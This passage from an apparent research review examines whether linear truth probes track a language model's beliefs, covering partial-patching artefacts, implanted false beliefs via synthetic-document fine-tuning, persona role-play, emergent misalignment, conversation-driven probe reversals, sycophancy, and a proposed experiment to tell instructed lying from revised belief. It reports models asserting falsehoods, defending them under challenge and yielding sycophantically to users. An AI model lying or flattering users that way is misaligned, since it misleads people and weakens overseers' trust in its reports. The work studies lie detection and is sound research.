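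The truth direction may also have reached an AUROC of 0.98 under the same instruction partly because s did not vary, as with Jayabahu's two models that gave every rival the same answer.

### When patching part of an activation misleads

To replace b alone, researchers patch one or a few directions and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov and colleagues (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't normally use the patched direction.

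Suppose an activation has two components. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but it has no effect on later layers. The second affects later layers, but it is 0 in every ordinary run. The Tokyo activation is therefore (1, 0) and the Chicago activation is (−1, 0). A researcher who has chosen the diagonal direction (1, 1) copies Chicago's value along it into the Tokyo run and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. This moves the Tokyo activation to (0, −1).

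The second component is now −1, and the answer changes. This component affects the answer but never tracks truth in ordinary runs. The patch set it using the component that does track truth, which has no effect of its own, and so created an activation that no ordinary run produces. This makes the diagonal look as if it encodes a belief that the model uses to answer, when it doesn't.

Patching both components in full would expose the problem, because it moves Tokyo to (−1, 0), where Chicago is, and the answer stays the same. A partial patch that has a larger effect than the full one is therefore a warning sign, as is a patched value outside the range found in ordinary runs. The risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction because patching it changes the answer, since that search can find the diagonal as easily as a direction the model uses.

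## Does the model reason from the claim it now makes?

If a model came to believe that Tokyo is in China, its answers to related questions should change too. It should advise a visitor to bring yuan, pick China from a list of countries, and correct an article that places the city in Japan. When challenged, it should defend this belief about as firmly as its others. A model that has only been told to answer one question falsely has no reason to do any of this.

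Researchers test these expectations in two ways. In a generalisation test, they ask the model a question whose answer depends on the claim. In a challenge test, they object to the claim and record whether the model still asserts it.

A model that is playing a role or reasoning from a supposition can draw the right conclusions from a claim it doesn't believe. Models also retract true claims, as Llama often did when users merely expressed doubt. A retraction is therefore weak evidence about what a model believes until we know how often the same model retracts true claims.

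### Premises and hypotheses

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of spreading inside the model. They placed premises before a hypothesis and measured how the premises changed the truth readout for the hypothesis. In one example, the question is whether New York's shortest days fall in December or June. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. Each premise ends with "is correct" or "is incorrect", and so does the final line, which assesses one of the two answers.

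These are the average readouts in Llama-2-7B from a logistic regression probe fitted without any premises. When no premises were given, the average readout over all hypotheses was 0.50.

| Premises | Hypothesis they support | Hypothesis they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Denied | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Denying the premises shrank the difference between the columns from 0.54 to 0.18. The premises are school science facts, so a model that relied on its own knowledge of them would have been unaffected by the word "incorrect". The readout therefore depends heavily on the claims in the text, even when they probably contradict what the model has learned. Schouten and colleagues also found no layer where a probe beat chance and was unaffected by the premises, so their probes didn't reveal a separate copy of the model's prior belief that stays fixed regardless of the text.

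The readout also responded to text that should make no difference. They define the premise effect as the readout after an affirmed premise minus the readout with no premise, and use it to scale the error:

error = |readout after irrelevant text − readout with no premise| / |premise effect|.

The same probe's error was 1.04 when random characters replaced the premises and 0.90 when unrelated sentences did. Nonsense therefore moved the readout about as far as a relevant premise, though not necessarily in a consistent direction. Fitting the probe on examples with premises lowered the errors to between 0.5 and 0.6. A readout that moves after a long prompt is weak evidence of reasoning unless an irrelevant prompt of similar length leaves it unchanged.

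A second dataset describes pictures that the model can't see. In that dataset, a supported hypothesis scored 0.67 after a prompt labeling the description correct and 0.71 after one labeling it incorrect. The probe seems to have responded to the subject matter more than to whether the text affirmed or denied it.

The researchers tested whether a premise's position along the truth direction affects the hypothesis by intervening in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. They moved affirmed premises towards false, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, and measured the hypothesis along the same direction. The measured values fell for hypotheses that the premises supported and rose for those they contradicted, as expected if the model uses the premise to assess the hypothesis. The largest change was about 10 percentage points, so the direction accounts for only part of the inference.

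This is some of the better evidence that a truth direction does more than summarise a sentence. But the experiment measured the outcome with another probe, not from the model's answers. The push may also have had the same effect as changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the text, in which case the model was reasoning from an edited premise that it didn't need to believe.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

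Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct believe 24 false claims. Some were plausible recent events, and others were as blatant as "Gravity follows an inverse cube law". They compared a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the model's weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the claim were true. Their tests for the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, instead of 350 °F, illustrate what they mean by belief depth.

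| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| Practical use | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget |
| Self-scrutiny | Answer after being told that its training included something false |
| Critique | Find the error in a text that recommends 450 °F |
| Debate | Respond to another model's objections over four turns |

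Editing the weights worked poorly. The prompted and fine-tuned models both used most of the false claims in practical tasks, causal questions and estimates. For both models, a standard truth probe fitted on general knowledge mostly rated the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, except on the most blatantly false claims.

When challenged, the prompted model often abandoned the claim, while the fine-tuned model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. So a prompt can reverse the readout and change the model's conclusions on related questions without making the model defend the claim.

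Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted model's underlying belief never changed. The collapse fits that conclusion, but it would also fit a belief that changed and then changed back. The prompted model has only one document supporting 450 °F, and a challenger gives it reasons to distrust that document, so dropping the claim could be sensible. In the self-scrutiny test, the challenge is also a new instruction to answer according to what the model "actually" believes, so a model that was playing along may have stopped because it was told to.

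Even fine-tuning showed a limit when the question format changed. A model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A researcher who ran only the first test could have reported a deep belief, and one who ran only the second could have reported none.

A stricter probe also distinguished most implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes missed only the most plausible falsehoods implanted by fine-tuning. But the researchers warn that a model may still believe a falsehood that a probe can distinguish from real knowledge. Their probe partly detected how "normal" a statement seemed, and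 the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

### Fifteen characters from the past

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the challenge and generalisation tests to role-play. They used 15 personas (ten historical figures and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist) and generated 120 statements per category for each persona. The main categories combine whether a statement is true today with whether the persona would have accepted it. These examples are for Charles Darwin in 1882.

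| Category | Example | True today? | Would Darwin accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | The luminiferous aether transmits light | No | Yes |
| Era-false | The Sun orbits the Earth | No | No |
| Era-true | Species evolve by natural selection | Yes | Yes |
| Era-disbelieved | The continents drift across the Earth | Yes | No |

The important comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements, because both are false today and cover similar topics. Other categories were modern facts, blatant falsehoods and simple facts accepted in every era.

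A system prompt was enough to make Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct identify as the persona in every test. The researchers also tried putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and a longer procedure called Open Character Training. Open Character Training trains the model on responses guided by a written description of the character, then on self-descriptions in character.

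For comparison, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, a side effect in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. About 6% of the resulting Llama model's answers to open-ended questions counted as misaligned.

They measured changes in the truth readout as lift, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. For the challenge test, they wrote the false claim into the model's previous reply and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." For the generalisation test, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it.

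| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Lift of false claims | Defends them | Reasons from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

General timidity doesn't fully explain the low rate of defence after persona fine-tuning, because the same models defended era-true claims 64.9% of the time and era-false claims 0.5% of the time. They also usually stayed in character. In a transcript from Sturgeon and colleagues, Darwin asserts that the aether carries light, then says when challenged that he is no physicist and spoke with too much certainty. The real Darwin might have been equally modest about physics, but modesty alone wouldn't explain why the models defended true claims so much more often.

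For single statements, the probe and the challenge test agree weakly. Fine-tuned personas defended statements about 7% of the time when the probe's readout was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The correlation was 0.21.

The case for a deep change under emergent misalignment is less clear than it looks in the table. The +0.28 covers only the two categories with the highest lifts of the 13 tested, denial of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, whereas the 56% and 82% cover all 13. Averaged over all 13, the lift in Llama is about +0.11. On ordinary factual claims, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", the lift was only +0.01, yet the misaligned models still defended false claims and reasoned from them at high rates. Across categories, lift didn't significantly predict either behaviour.

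The Llama version defended true claims only 35% of the time, so these models didn't simply defend every claim. But if a model defends a false claim about Paris while the readout doesn't change, that is poor evidence that its belief about Paris has changed. The generalisation test has a similar weakness. The false claim is still in the conversation when the model is asked the follow-up question, so the model may answer consistently with its own last message without believing it. The causal questions in *Believe It or Not* never mention the implanted claim, so they are a better guide to what the model would use unprompted, at least when the claim isn't in the system prompt.

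The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between misalignment and role-play. When each was trained on 7,049 examples, a model playing Ada Lovelace defended 3.3% of the claims believed in her era, while a misaligned model defended 45.8% of its false claims. However, the two models were tested on different claims, so the comparison doesn't control for what the researchers asked about.

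### How a large gap can come from little change

Sturgeon and colleagues say that role-play barely changes the truth representation, but they also report large "protection gaps" of +0.86 for system prompting and +0.93 for persona fine-tuning. The two claims are compatible because the gap compares one change with another:

protection gap = change in era-believed score − change in era-false score.

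Under the persona prompts, scores fell in every category, but least for era-believed statements. At layer 30, the era-believed score fell by 0.91 and the era-false score by 1.88. The gap is −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97, even though the persona's own beliefs now score as less true on the probe than before. After persona fine-tuning, the era-believed score fell by 0.07 and the era-false score by 1.67, so nearly all of the gap came from the drop in era-false scores.

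The gap of +0.93 is also in raw probe scores, while the lift of +0.05 is on a scale from average false to average true, so their sizes can't be compared. On the scale used for lift, era-believed statements averaged 0.43 after persona fine-tuning, still on the false side of the midpoint, and era-true statements averaged 0.86. Since the lift was only 0.05, the era-believed statements must have started at about 0.38, probably because many of them sound plausible.

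The layer-30 figures illustrate the arithmetic but are a poor measure of belief, because the probe was trained on plain text and did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama when checked on chat-formatted statements. The reported gaps of +0.86 and +0.93 come from layer 56, where the probe's AUROC on such statements was 0.92.

The prompts do seem to favour what the persona would accept, but a sizeable part of the gap in Llama comes from putting any facts, or any historical lives, before the statement. With 32 facts from the persona's own biography in the prompt, Llama's gap at layer 30 was +0.88. Facts from other personas' lives gave +0.67, and neutral encyclopaedia facts gave about +0.33. In Qwen3-8B, however, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

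### Which probe to use when training turns the direction

In Llama, the truth directions before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. If an activation moves one unit along the new direction, a probe frozen along the old one measures only 0.58 units. A refitted probe uses the new direction, but then part of any difference in scores may come from changing the probe.

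Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the probe for each trained model, then checked the result with the frozen probe. For statements denying historical atrocities, the lift was +0.29 with refitted probes and +0.48 with the frozen one. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were +0.16 and +0.52. The lift therefore appears without refitting, but its size depends heavily on the choice of probe.

The choice matters even more for Open Character Training. The +0.124 in the table above is a protection gap at layer 30, not a simple lift. At layer 56, the gap is +0.201 with refitted probes, +0.04 with the frozen probe, and +0.39 if the researchers keep the frozen direction but recompute where 0 and 1 lie in the trained model. All three values are positive, but +0.04 would support a claim of almost no change and +0.39 a claim of substantial change.

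The researchers contrast the cosine of 0.58 after misalignment with 0.97 after persona fine-tuning, and suggest that misalignment reshapes the model's worldview while role-play selects a character that was already available. But the two cosines come from different layers, 0.58 from layer 56 and 0.97 from layer 30. At layer 56, the average cosine is 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after Open Character Training. Open Character Training changed the direction more than misalignment did, so the size of that change is a poor measure of how much the model's beliefs changed.

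### Opposite day

Role-play had a much larger effect on the readout in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, which Lampinen, Li and colleagues published in January 2026. They mainly tested Gemma-3-27B, an instruction-tuned model, on yes-or-no questions. For each question, they supplied "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and read the activation on that answer token. If φ is the probe's score, the margin for a set of questions is

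margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)].

A positive margin means that the probe tends to favour correct answers, and a negative one that it tends to favour wrong ones.

The first experiment used a three-turn prompt in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives inverted answers, for example that the Earth is larger than the Sun. A probe fitted without this prompt had cleanly separated correct answers from wrong ones. The separation weakened after the announcement and reversed after the examples, so that the probe scored wrong answers above correct ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

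Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes were detecting which behaviour the context called for. So they replaced the factuality probe with one fitted on both ordinary and opposite-day versions of the same questions.

### Conversations that reverse only some answers

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't written. One, from earlier research, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the mixed-fit probe's margin stayed positive on general questions but turned negative on questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed too, as its accuracy shows.

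| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The reversal is selective, but not perfectly so. Accuracy on identity questions fell to 63.3% after the chakras conversation, perhaps because a model that has called itself a god is less likely to describe itself as a language model. The labels for consciousness questions are also less certain than those for geography questions. The researchers count denying subjective experience as the factual answer, and they included the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

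Mixed fitting didn't prevent the reversal, but the model could still hold an answer separate from the one it gives. The opposite-day examples trained the probe to ignore an explicit instruction to invert everything, whereas the conversations changed only certain answers and contained no such instruction. The probe could still have partly tracked "what this character would say" because the fitting data never separated that from truth.

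Checks on the conversations ruled out some simpler explanations. The readout also reversed when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as similar as possible, so the effect doesn't require another model's words. The effect appeared as soon as factuality became reliably decodable, at about layers 24 to 26, and lasted through the later layers, so a late layer wasn't reversing answers that the probe had ranked correctly earlier.

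In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. After a few turns, the readout swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Gradually accumulating evidence wouldn't normally produce that pattern, because each copy sees both sides' earlier arguments. A role that changes with each message explains it more naturally.

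Fiction changed the readout much less than the conversation did. The readout for related questions hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. Both stories contained the relevant claims, so reading them wasn't enough to cause a reversal.

A change of role also partly undid the effect. The researchers added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin moved back towards the correct answers but stayed negative. The margin on general questions also shrank, for reasons the researchers can't explain, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

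Lampinen and colleagues interpret all this as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* instead treats examples in a prompt as evidence that gradually changes a model's beliefs. Both views can be right if the beliefs that change are about which character the model should play. Evidence about the character could then accumulate while the model's information about chakras stays the same.

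The conversation experiments can't show whether that information stayed the same. The researchers probed the model on an answer it had already received, so they couldn't directly test whether the representation caused that answer. They acknowledge this and add that asking the question may itself shift the role. They tested few conversations and didn't identify the mechanism. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion one showed little reliable change. Qwen3-14B reproduced the opposite-day result but answered the consciousness questions at close to chance even without a conversation, which left no baseline for measuring a change.

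The steering experiment used a different direction from the factuality probe's, fitted to activations just before the answer to predict "Yes" or "No". With no earlier text, pushing along this direction made "Yes" more likely, as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "No" more likely, while in the consciousness conversation its effect stayed much the same. An intervention that works in a short prompt can therefore have the opposite effect later in a conversation. This doesn't show what the factuality probe was measuring, though, because that probe used activations at a different token.

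### Why the two 2026 studies seem to disagree

One study found that conversations can reverse the readout, and the other found that personas barely move it. The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Conversation study | Persona study |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Context | The assistant makes the false claims itself over several turns | A persona description or biography, without the test claims |
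| Where the probe reads | "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's reply | The end of a statement in the user's message |
| Data for fitting | Chat questions, with and without opposite day | Plain statements, outside any chat |
| Main measure | Correct answer against wrong answer | Rise in the score of false statements |

Some of the disagreement comes from the measures themselves. A margin falls when the wrong answer's score rises or the correct answer's score drops, while lift on false statements reflects only the rise. A persona could therefore reduce the margin without much lift by lowering the correct answer's score.

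The position may matter because an answer token in the assistant's reply can carry information about whether the answer suits the assistant's current role. The model can assess a statement in the user's message as someone else's claim, without adopting it. But Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant change in their results when they rescored their statements in the assistant's turn, so who is speaking probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. They didn't report a version that reads a bare "Yes" or "No".

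What the context says seems a better explanation. In *Believe It or Not*, the system prompt argued for the claim that the probe later scored, and the readout reversed. The Llama model was the same size as the one in the persona study. The chakras conversation also presents its claims as true. A biography of Darwin, however, needn't mention the aether, and a science fiction story mentions its claims without asserting them. On this account, the readout reverses when the context presents specific claims as true, and moves much less when the model has to infer them from a character.

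That would reconcile the findings, but it remains a guess because the studies used different probes. A direct comparison would keep the model, probe and token position fixed and vary whether Darwin has already asserted the aether claim in the conversation. It would also need a condition where he has discussed the aether without endorsing it, because irrelevant text strongly moved the readouts that Schouten and colleagues measured.

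### When the model has to act

Long contexts can change what a model does as well as what it answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after having them debate, read or do research. They measured behaviour with tasks where each choice of tool or action implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. Another model judged which position the action reflected.

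The percentages below are the share of cases in which the position changed. The persuasion results are for information-based arguments. The debates and the persuasion both lasted ten rounds.

| Model and activity | Stated view changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
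| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Stated views changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. In debates, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views, so asking a model what it thinks can miss some of the effect of a long context.

The topics were moral dilemmas, safety requests and political questions rather than settled facts, so a truth probe would have no clear labels to test against. In a debate, a model also has a side to argue and may keep arguing it afterwards. That explanation works less well for reading, where nobody assigns the model a position. But an action that follows the text could still reflect either a changed view or a guess about what the user wants. Geng and colleagues leave the study of the models' internal representations to later work.

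## Which combinations of tests separate the explanations

Most of the tests described so far give the same result under at least two of the three explanations. The table below covers the case where a model that knows the facts gives false answers under a lying prompt in a two-answer task, and a frozen probe's readout has already reversed. "Answer component" means the part of the activation along the difference between the honest and lying truth directions. Other explanations that predict the same result are listed in brackets.

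| Test | Separate answer | Rotated direction | Revised belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Reverses (all three) | Reverses (all three) | Reverses (all three) |
| Refitted probe | Succeeds (all three) | Succeeds (all three) | Succeeds (all three) |
| Mixed-fit probe | Succeeds (also rotated) | Succeeds unless the turn is close to 180° (also separate) | Fails unless a copy of the fact remains (also a turn close to 180°) |
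| Cosine between contexts | Anywhere below 0 (also rotated) | Anywhere below 0 (also separate) | Close to −1 (the others can reach it) |
| Layer-wise decoding | True answer then false, or false throughout (all three) | True answer then false, or false throughout (all three) | True answer then false, or false throughout (all three) |
| Answer component replaced, first answer scored | Becomes true (all three) | Becomes true (all three) | Becomes true (all three) |
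| Later question that depends on the fact | Follows the fact (also rotated) | Follows the fact (also separate) | Follows the false claim (neither) |
| Answer component replaced, later question scored | Still follows the fact (neither) | Stops following the fact (neither) | Follows the fact again (neither) |

### Separate answer against rotated direction

Suppose the frozen readout has reversed, and the logit lens shows the true answer at a middle layer and the false one at the end. These results fit both the explanation that the model kept the fact and added a false answer and the rotated-direction explanation, because with two answers both explanations give the same activations at every layer. A mixed-fit probe can't separate them either, because it succeeds under both.

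A question with four possible answers separates the tied explanations. Suppose we ask the model which country Tokyo is in, offer Japan, China, Kenya and Brazil as options, and tell it to answer falsely, and it chooses China. Each option has its own b and s. Japan has b = +1 and s = −1, China has b = −1 and s = +1, and Kenya and Brazil have −1 for both. On the revised-belief explanation, let b instead be −0.6 for Japan, +0.6 for China and −1 for the other two. With the invented activations used so far, a probe fitted under the honest prompt gives these scores under the lying prompt.

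| Option | Separate answer | Rotated direction | Revised belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (true) | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| China (the model's answer) | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Kenya and Brazil | −5 | +3 | −5 |

If the truth direction has turned, Kenya scores as high as China because both are equally false. If the probe detects the answer the model is about to give, only China scores higher. The direction could also turn differently for each lie, but then it would carry information about the coming answer, and the two explanations would differ little.

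The separate-answer and revised-belief columns are identical, so this comparison can't tell a false answer from a false belief.

### Separate answer against revised belief

Patching can't separate the explanations either if researchers score only the first answer. If they set the answer component to its honest value and the model answers Japan, the replacement may have changed only the coming answer. But on the revised-belief explanation, the replacement restores the original belief, because the honest and lying truth directions are opposite and the component therefore includes everything related to truth.

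In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Llama-3-8B completed sentences about which language a person speaks, after a run of false sentences. Intervening in the model's truth subspace tended to raise the probability of the correct language. The intervention may have removed a push towards a false answer or undone a change in what the model took to be true.

A revised belief is a plausible explanation when the pressure comes from a user's opinion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions along with a claim that favoured a wrong option. A user's claim shifted the answers about as much when the prompt said only a private grader would see them as when it said the user would. If the models had kept their own view and agreed for the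 user's benefit, the shift should have been smaller when only the grader would see the answers. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had a better record of accuracy, as they should if they treat claims as evidence.

Models that were less easily swayed by users were also less responsive to better sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also changed its answer for a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In open models, zeroing a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy also weakened the response to corrections from reliable sources.

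These results weaken the assumption that b stays fixed when a user states an opinion, but they don't show that b changes. A model could have learned to copy a recommended option into its answer regardless of who is watching, without using that option for anything else. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond its output.

The mixed-fit probe helps somewhat with this pair. If it ranks Japan above China under the lying prompt, some trace of the fact survived, but the researcher still needs to find out whether the model uses it.

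### Rotated direction against revised belief

These two explanations are easier to separate. A mixed-fit probe should succeed if the direction turned by 127 degrees and fail if the belief reversed. Kenya and Brazil should score high in the first case and low in the second. In a two-answer task, the explanations become hard to separate with probes if the turn approaches 180 degrees, because a fact encoded along the opposite direction then looks exactly like the opposite fact.

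A later question that depends on the fact can still separate the explanations when the model encodes that fact along a new direction, provided the later layers can use the new direction. A model that still represents Tokyo as being in Japan should answer accordingly, whereas a model that now takes Tokyo to be in China should answer as if it were there.

### Replacing the answer component, then asking a dependent question

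Suppose the instruction to lie covers only the first answer. The conversation then continues with a price list, in which a parcel costs $40 to Japan, $55 to China, $70 to Kenya and $85 to Brazil. The user asks for the price of a parcel to that city. The prices are made up and change on every trial, so the model can't have memorised a link between Tokyo and $40.

Researchers first ask the question without replacing anything. The model should answer $40 if it still represents Tokyo as being in Japan, whichever direction encodes that fact, and $55 if it now represents Tokyo as being in China. The researchers then replace the answer component at the tokens that name the options and ask again.

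On the separate-answer explanation, the first answer becomes Japan, and the price stays at $40 because the belief component hasn't moved.

Under the rotated-direction explanation, the same replacement gives Japan a score of −3 along the rotated direction, (1, −2). The wrong options move from (−1, 2) to (−1, −2) and score +3. The model now treats Japan as the only wrong option, so it picks Japan when it lies and then gives another country's price.

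On the revised-belief explanation, the replacement restores the honest activation. The first answer becomes Japan, and the price returns from $55 to $40.

The first answer is Japan under all three explanations, so only the price can distinguish them. The price stays right if the explanation is a separate answer, goes wrong if it is a rotation, and recovers if it is a revised belief.

An unchanged price is the weakest of these results, because the model may have looked up Tokyo's country again. Researchers therefore need a second replacement that should change the price. They could copy the complete activations for the four options from an honest run about Nairobi. If the price moves to Kenya's $70, the model uses those activations to answer the later question.

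*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) suggests this can work. The researchers showed a vision-language model a Canadian flag and asked for the administrative division that contains the country's capital. Replacing the country-related parts of the activation changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same kind of replacement failed on a question about the capital's airport code. The researchers tested only 40 such cases, and control improved when they also replaced parts related to the capital. Some items will probably fail this check in any model, and an unchanged price on those items is not evidence either way.

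A dependent question is also useless if the model can answer it without the intermediate fact. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives the example of asking for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, which a model might answer without representing Justin Bieber. Asking which currency a visitor to Tokyo needs has the same weakness, since a model may link Tokyo to the yen directly, but the price list avoids this problem.

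### The experiment in order

Researchers begin with cities in the four countries. They keep a city only if the model names its country correctly in every arrangement of the options and gets the price right under an honest prompt. Chen and colleagues screened their science questions in much the same way. The prompt leaves out the city's country, so the model must supply it. Cities whose country the model identifies no better than chance form a separate set of unknown facts.

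An activation can reflect only the text up to that point, and when "Japan" first appears, the other options may not have appeared yet. The prompt therefore puts the instruction first and lists the four countries twice, and the probes read activations from the second list. The random answer letters come after that list, so they can't explain the readout.

The researchers next write several families of prompts, such as a direct instruction to lie, a game with a rival, a user's wrong opinion and a character with mistaken views. Each family needs several wordings, an honest counterpart, and a follow-up that asks the model to state the price truthfully. The researchers fit probes on some families and test them on another, because accuracy can drop sharply on unfamiliar prompts. In *Representations in Motion*, a classifier that sorted runs into honest answers, successful lies and failed lies was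 90% accurate on familiar instructions and 77% accurate on new wordings. A classifier fitted on explicit instructions to lie fell to 68% on role-play scenarios that never ask for a lie.

The researchers then run the prompts and count false answers separately for each true country. Suppose a model always answers Brazil under the lying prompt. If the four countries are equally common, 75% of its answers are false, which looks like fairly good compliance. The separate counts show that the rate is 100% for cities in Japan, China and Kenya and 0% for cities in Brazil, so the model's answer doesn't depend on where the city is.

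Next, the researchers fit frozen, refitted and mixed-fit probes, each on the same number of examples about cities, and test them on other subjects, such as chemical symbols. They report separate AUROCs for the true option against the lie the model chose and against the wrong options it didn't choose.

An experiment by von Klinski and colleagues suggests that mixed fitting works when the model supplies the facts. They fitted a probe on true and false answers about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, including answers to questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. They then tested it in Llama-3.3-70B on true and false answers that followed the same persona prompt. The probe had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.607 for one fitted on plain statements alone. Both probes read a token that follows the answer or statement, so the result applies to answers the model has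 already received, not ones it is preparing.

A validation step can produce a false reversal. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) accepted a truth direction only at layers where its AUROC on held-out statements reached 0.90. The statements came in closely matched pairs, one true and one false. When the split separated the two statements in a pair, AUROC could fall below 0.5 at layers with no truth signal, which looks like a reversal. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split avoids this.

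Comparing a probe with the output probabilities can also show how much of the probe's signal is present in the output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's YES logit minus its NO logit, which required no training, had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the signal had reached the output.

For the replacement, researchers choose the layer and direction on one set of questions, then keep them unchanged for the test. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) chose its patching sites on 128 questions and tested them on 512 others. It also patched both ways between conditions and required each effect to have the same sign as in the first set. Patching both ways here would mean copying the honest value into lying runs and the lying value into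 honest runs. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) shows how to replace only the part of an activation that lies along a probe's direction.

The researchers should also vary where they patch. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activations between two versions of a model, either at the tokens of the text being judged or at the tokens after it. This helps separate what a model represents about the text from how it turns that representation into an answer. In the Tokyo experiment, the corresponding places are the second list of countries and the tokens between that list and the first answer.

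Finally, the model gets the price question. If its first answer stayed in the conversation, the model might base its price on the word "China" or "Japan" in that answer. The researchers can instead read the first answer from the next-token probabilities and insert the same neutral reply, such as "Recorded", in every run. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) similarly held the answer fixed in every condition when studying models' explanations.

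### Invented results for each explanation

The numbers below are invented. They describe one family of lying prompts. With these prompts, the model gives the true country as its first answer only 4% of the time. The top four rows are AUROCs.

| Invented result | Separate answer | Rotated direction | Revised belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, true option against the chosen lie | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
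| Frozen probe, true option against other wrong options | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Refitted probe, true option against the chosen lie | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mixed-fit probe, true option against the chosen lie | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the honest and lying directions | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.94 |
| Correct price, nothing replaced | 93% | 91% | 12% |
| True first answer after replacing the answer component | 86% | 84% | 88% |
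| Correct price after the same replacement | 92% | 24% | 83% |

In the separate-answer column, the frozen probe ranks the lie first, the truth second, and the other wrong options below both. The mixed-fit probe detects the fact, and the model uses it when giving the price. Replacing the answer component changes the first answer in most runs but barely affects the price. If copying activations from the Nairobi run changes the price to Kenya's in, say, 78% of runs, we can rule out the possibility that the replaced positions have no effect on the price.

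The rotated-direction column has the same mixed-fit result and almost the same cosine. But the wrong options that the model didn't choose score as high as the lie, and replacing the component lowers the price result from 91% to 24%. That drop would be hard to explain if the component carried only the first answer.

In the revised-belief column, the mixed-fit probe ranks the lie above the truth, and the model usually gives the price for the false country. The replacement brings both the first answer and the price back to the true country. The price before the replacement matters because, on its own, the 83% measured afterwards would look much like the separate-answer result.

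### Controls

A mixed-fit probe should score about 0.5 on the unknown facts. A score of 0.8 would mean it is detecting something else about the options, such as how well known each country is. Refitting the probe on shuffled labels gives another baseline, which Chen and colleagues used for their head probes.

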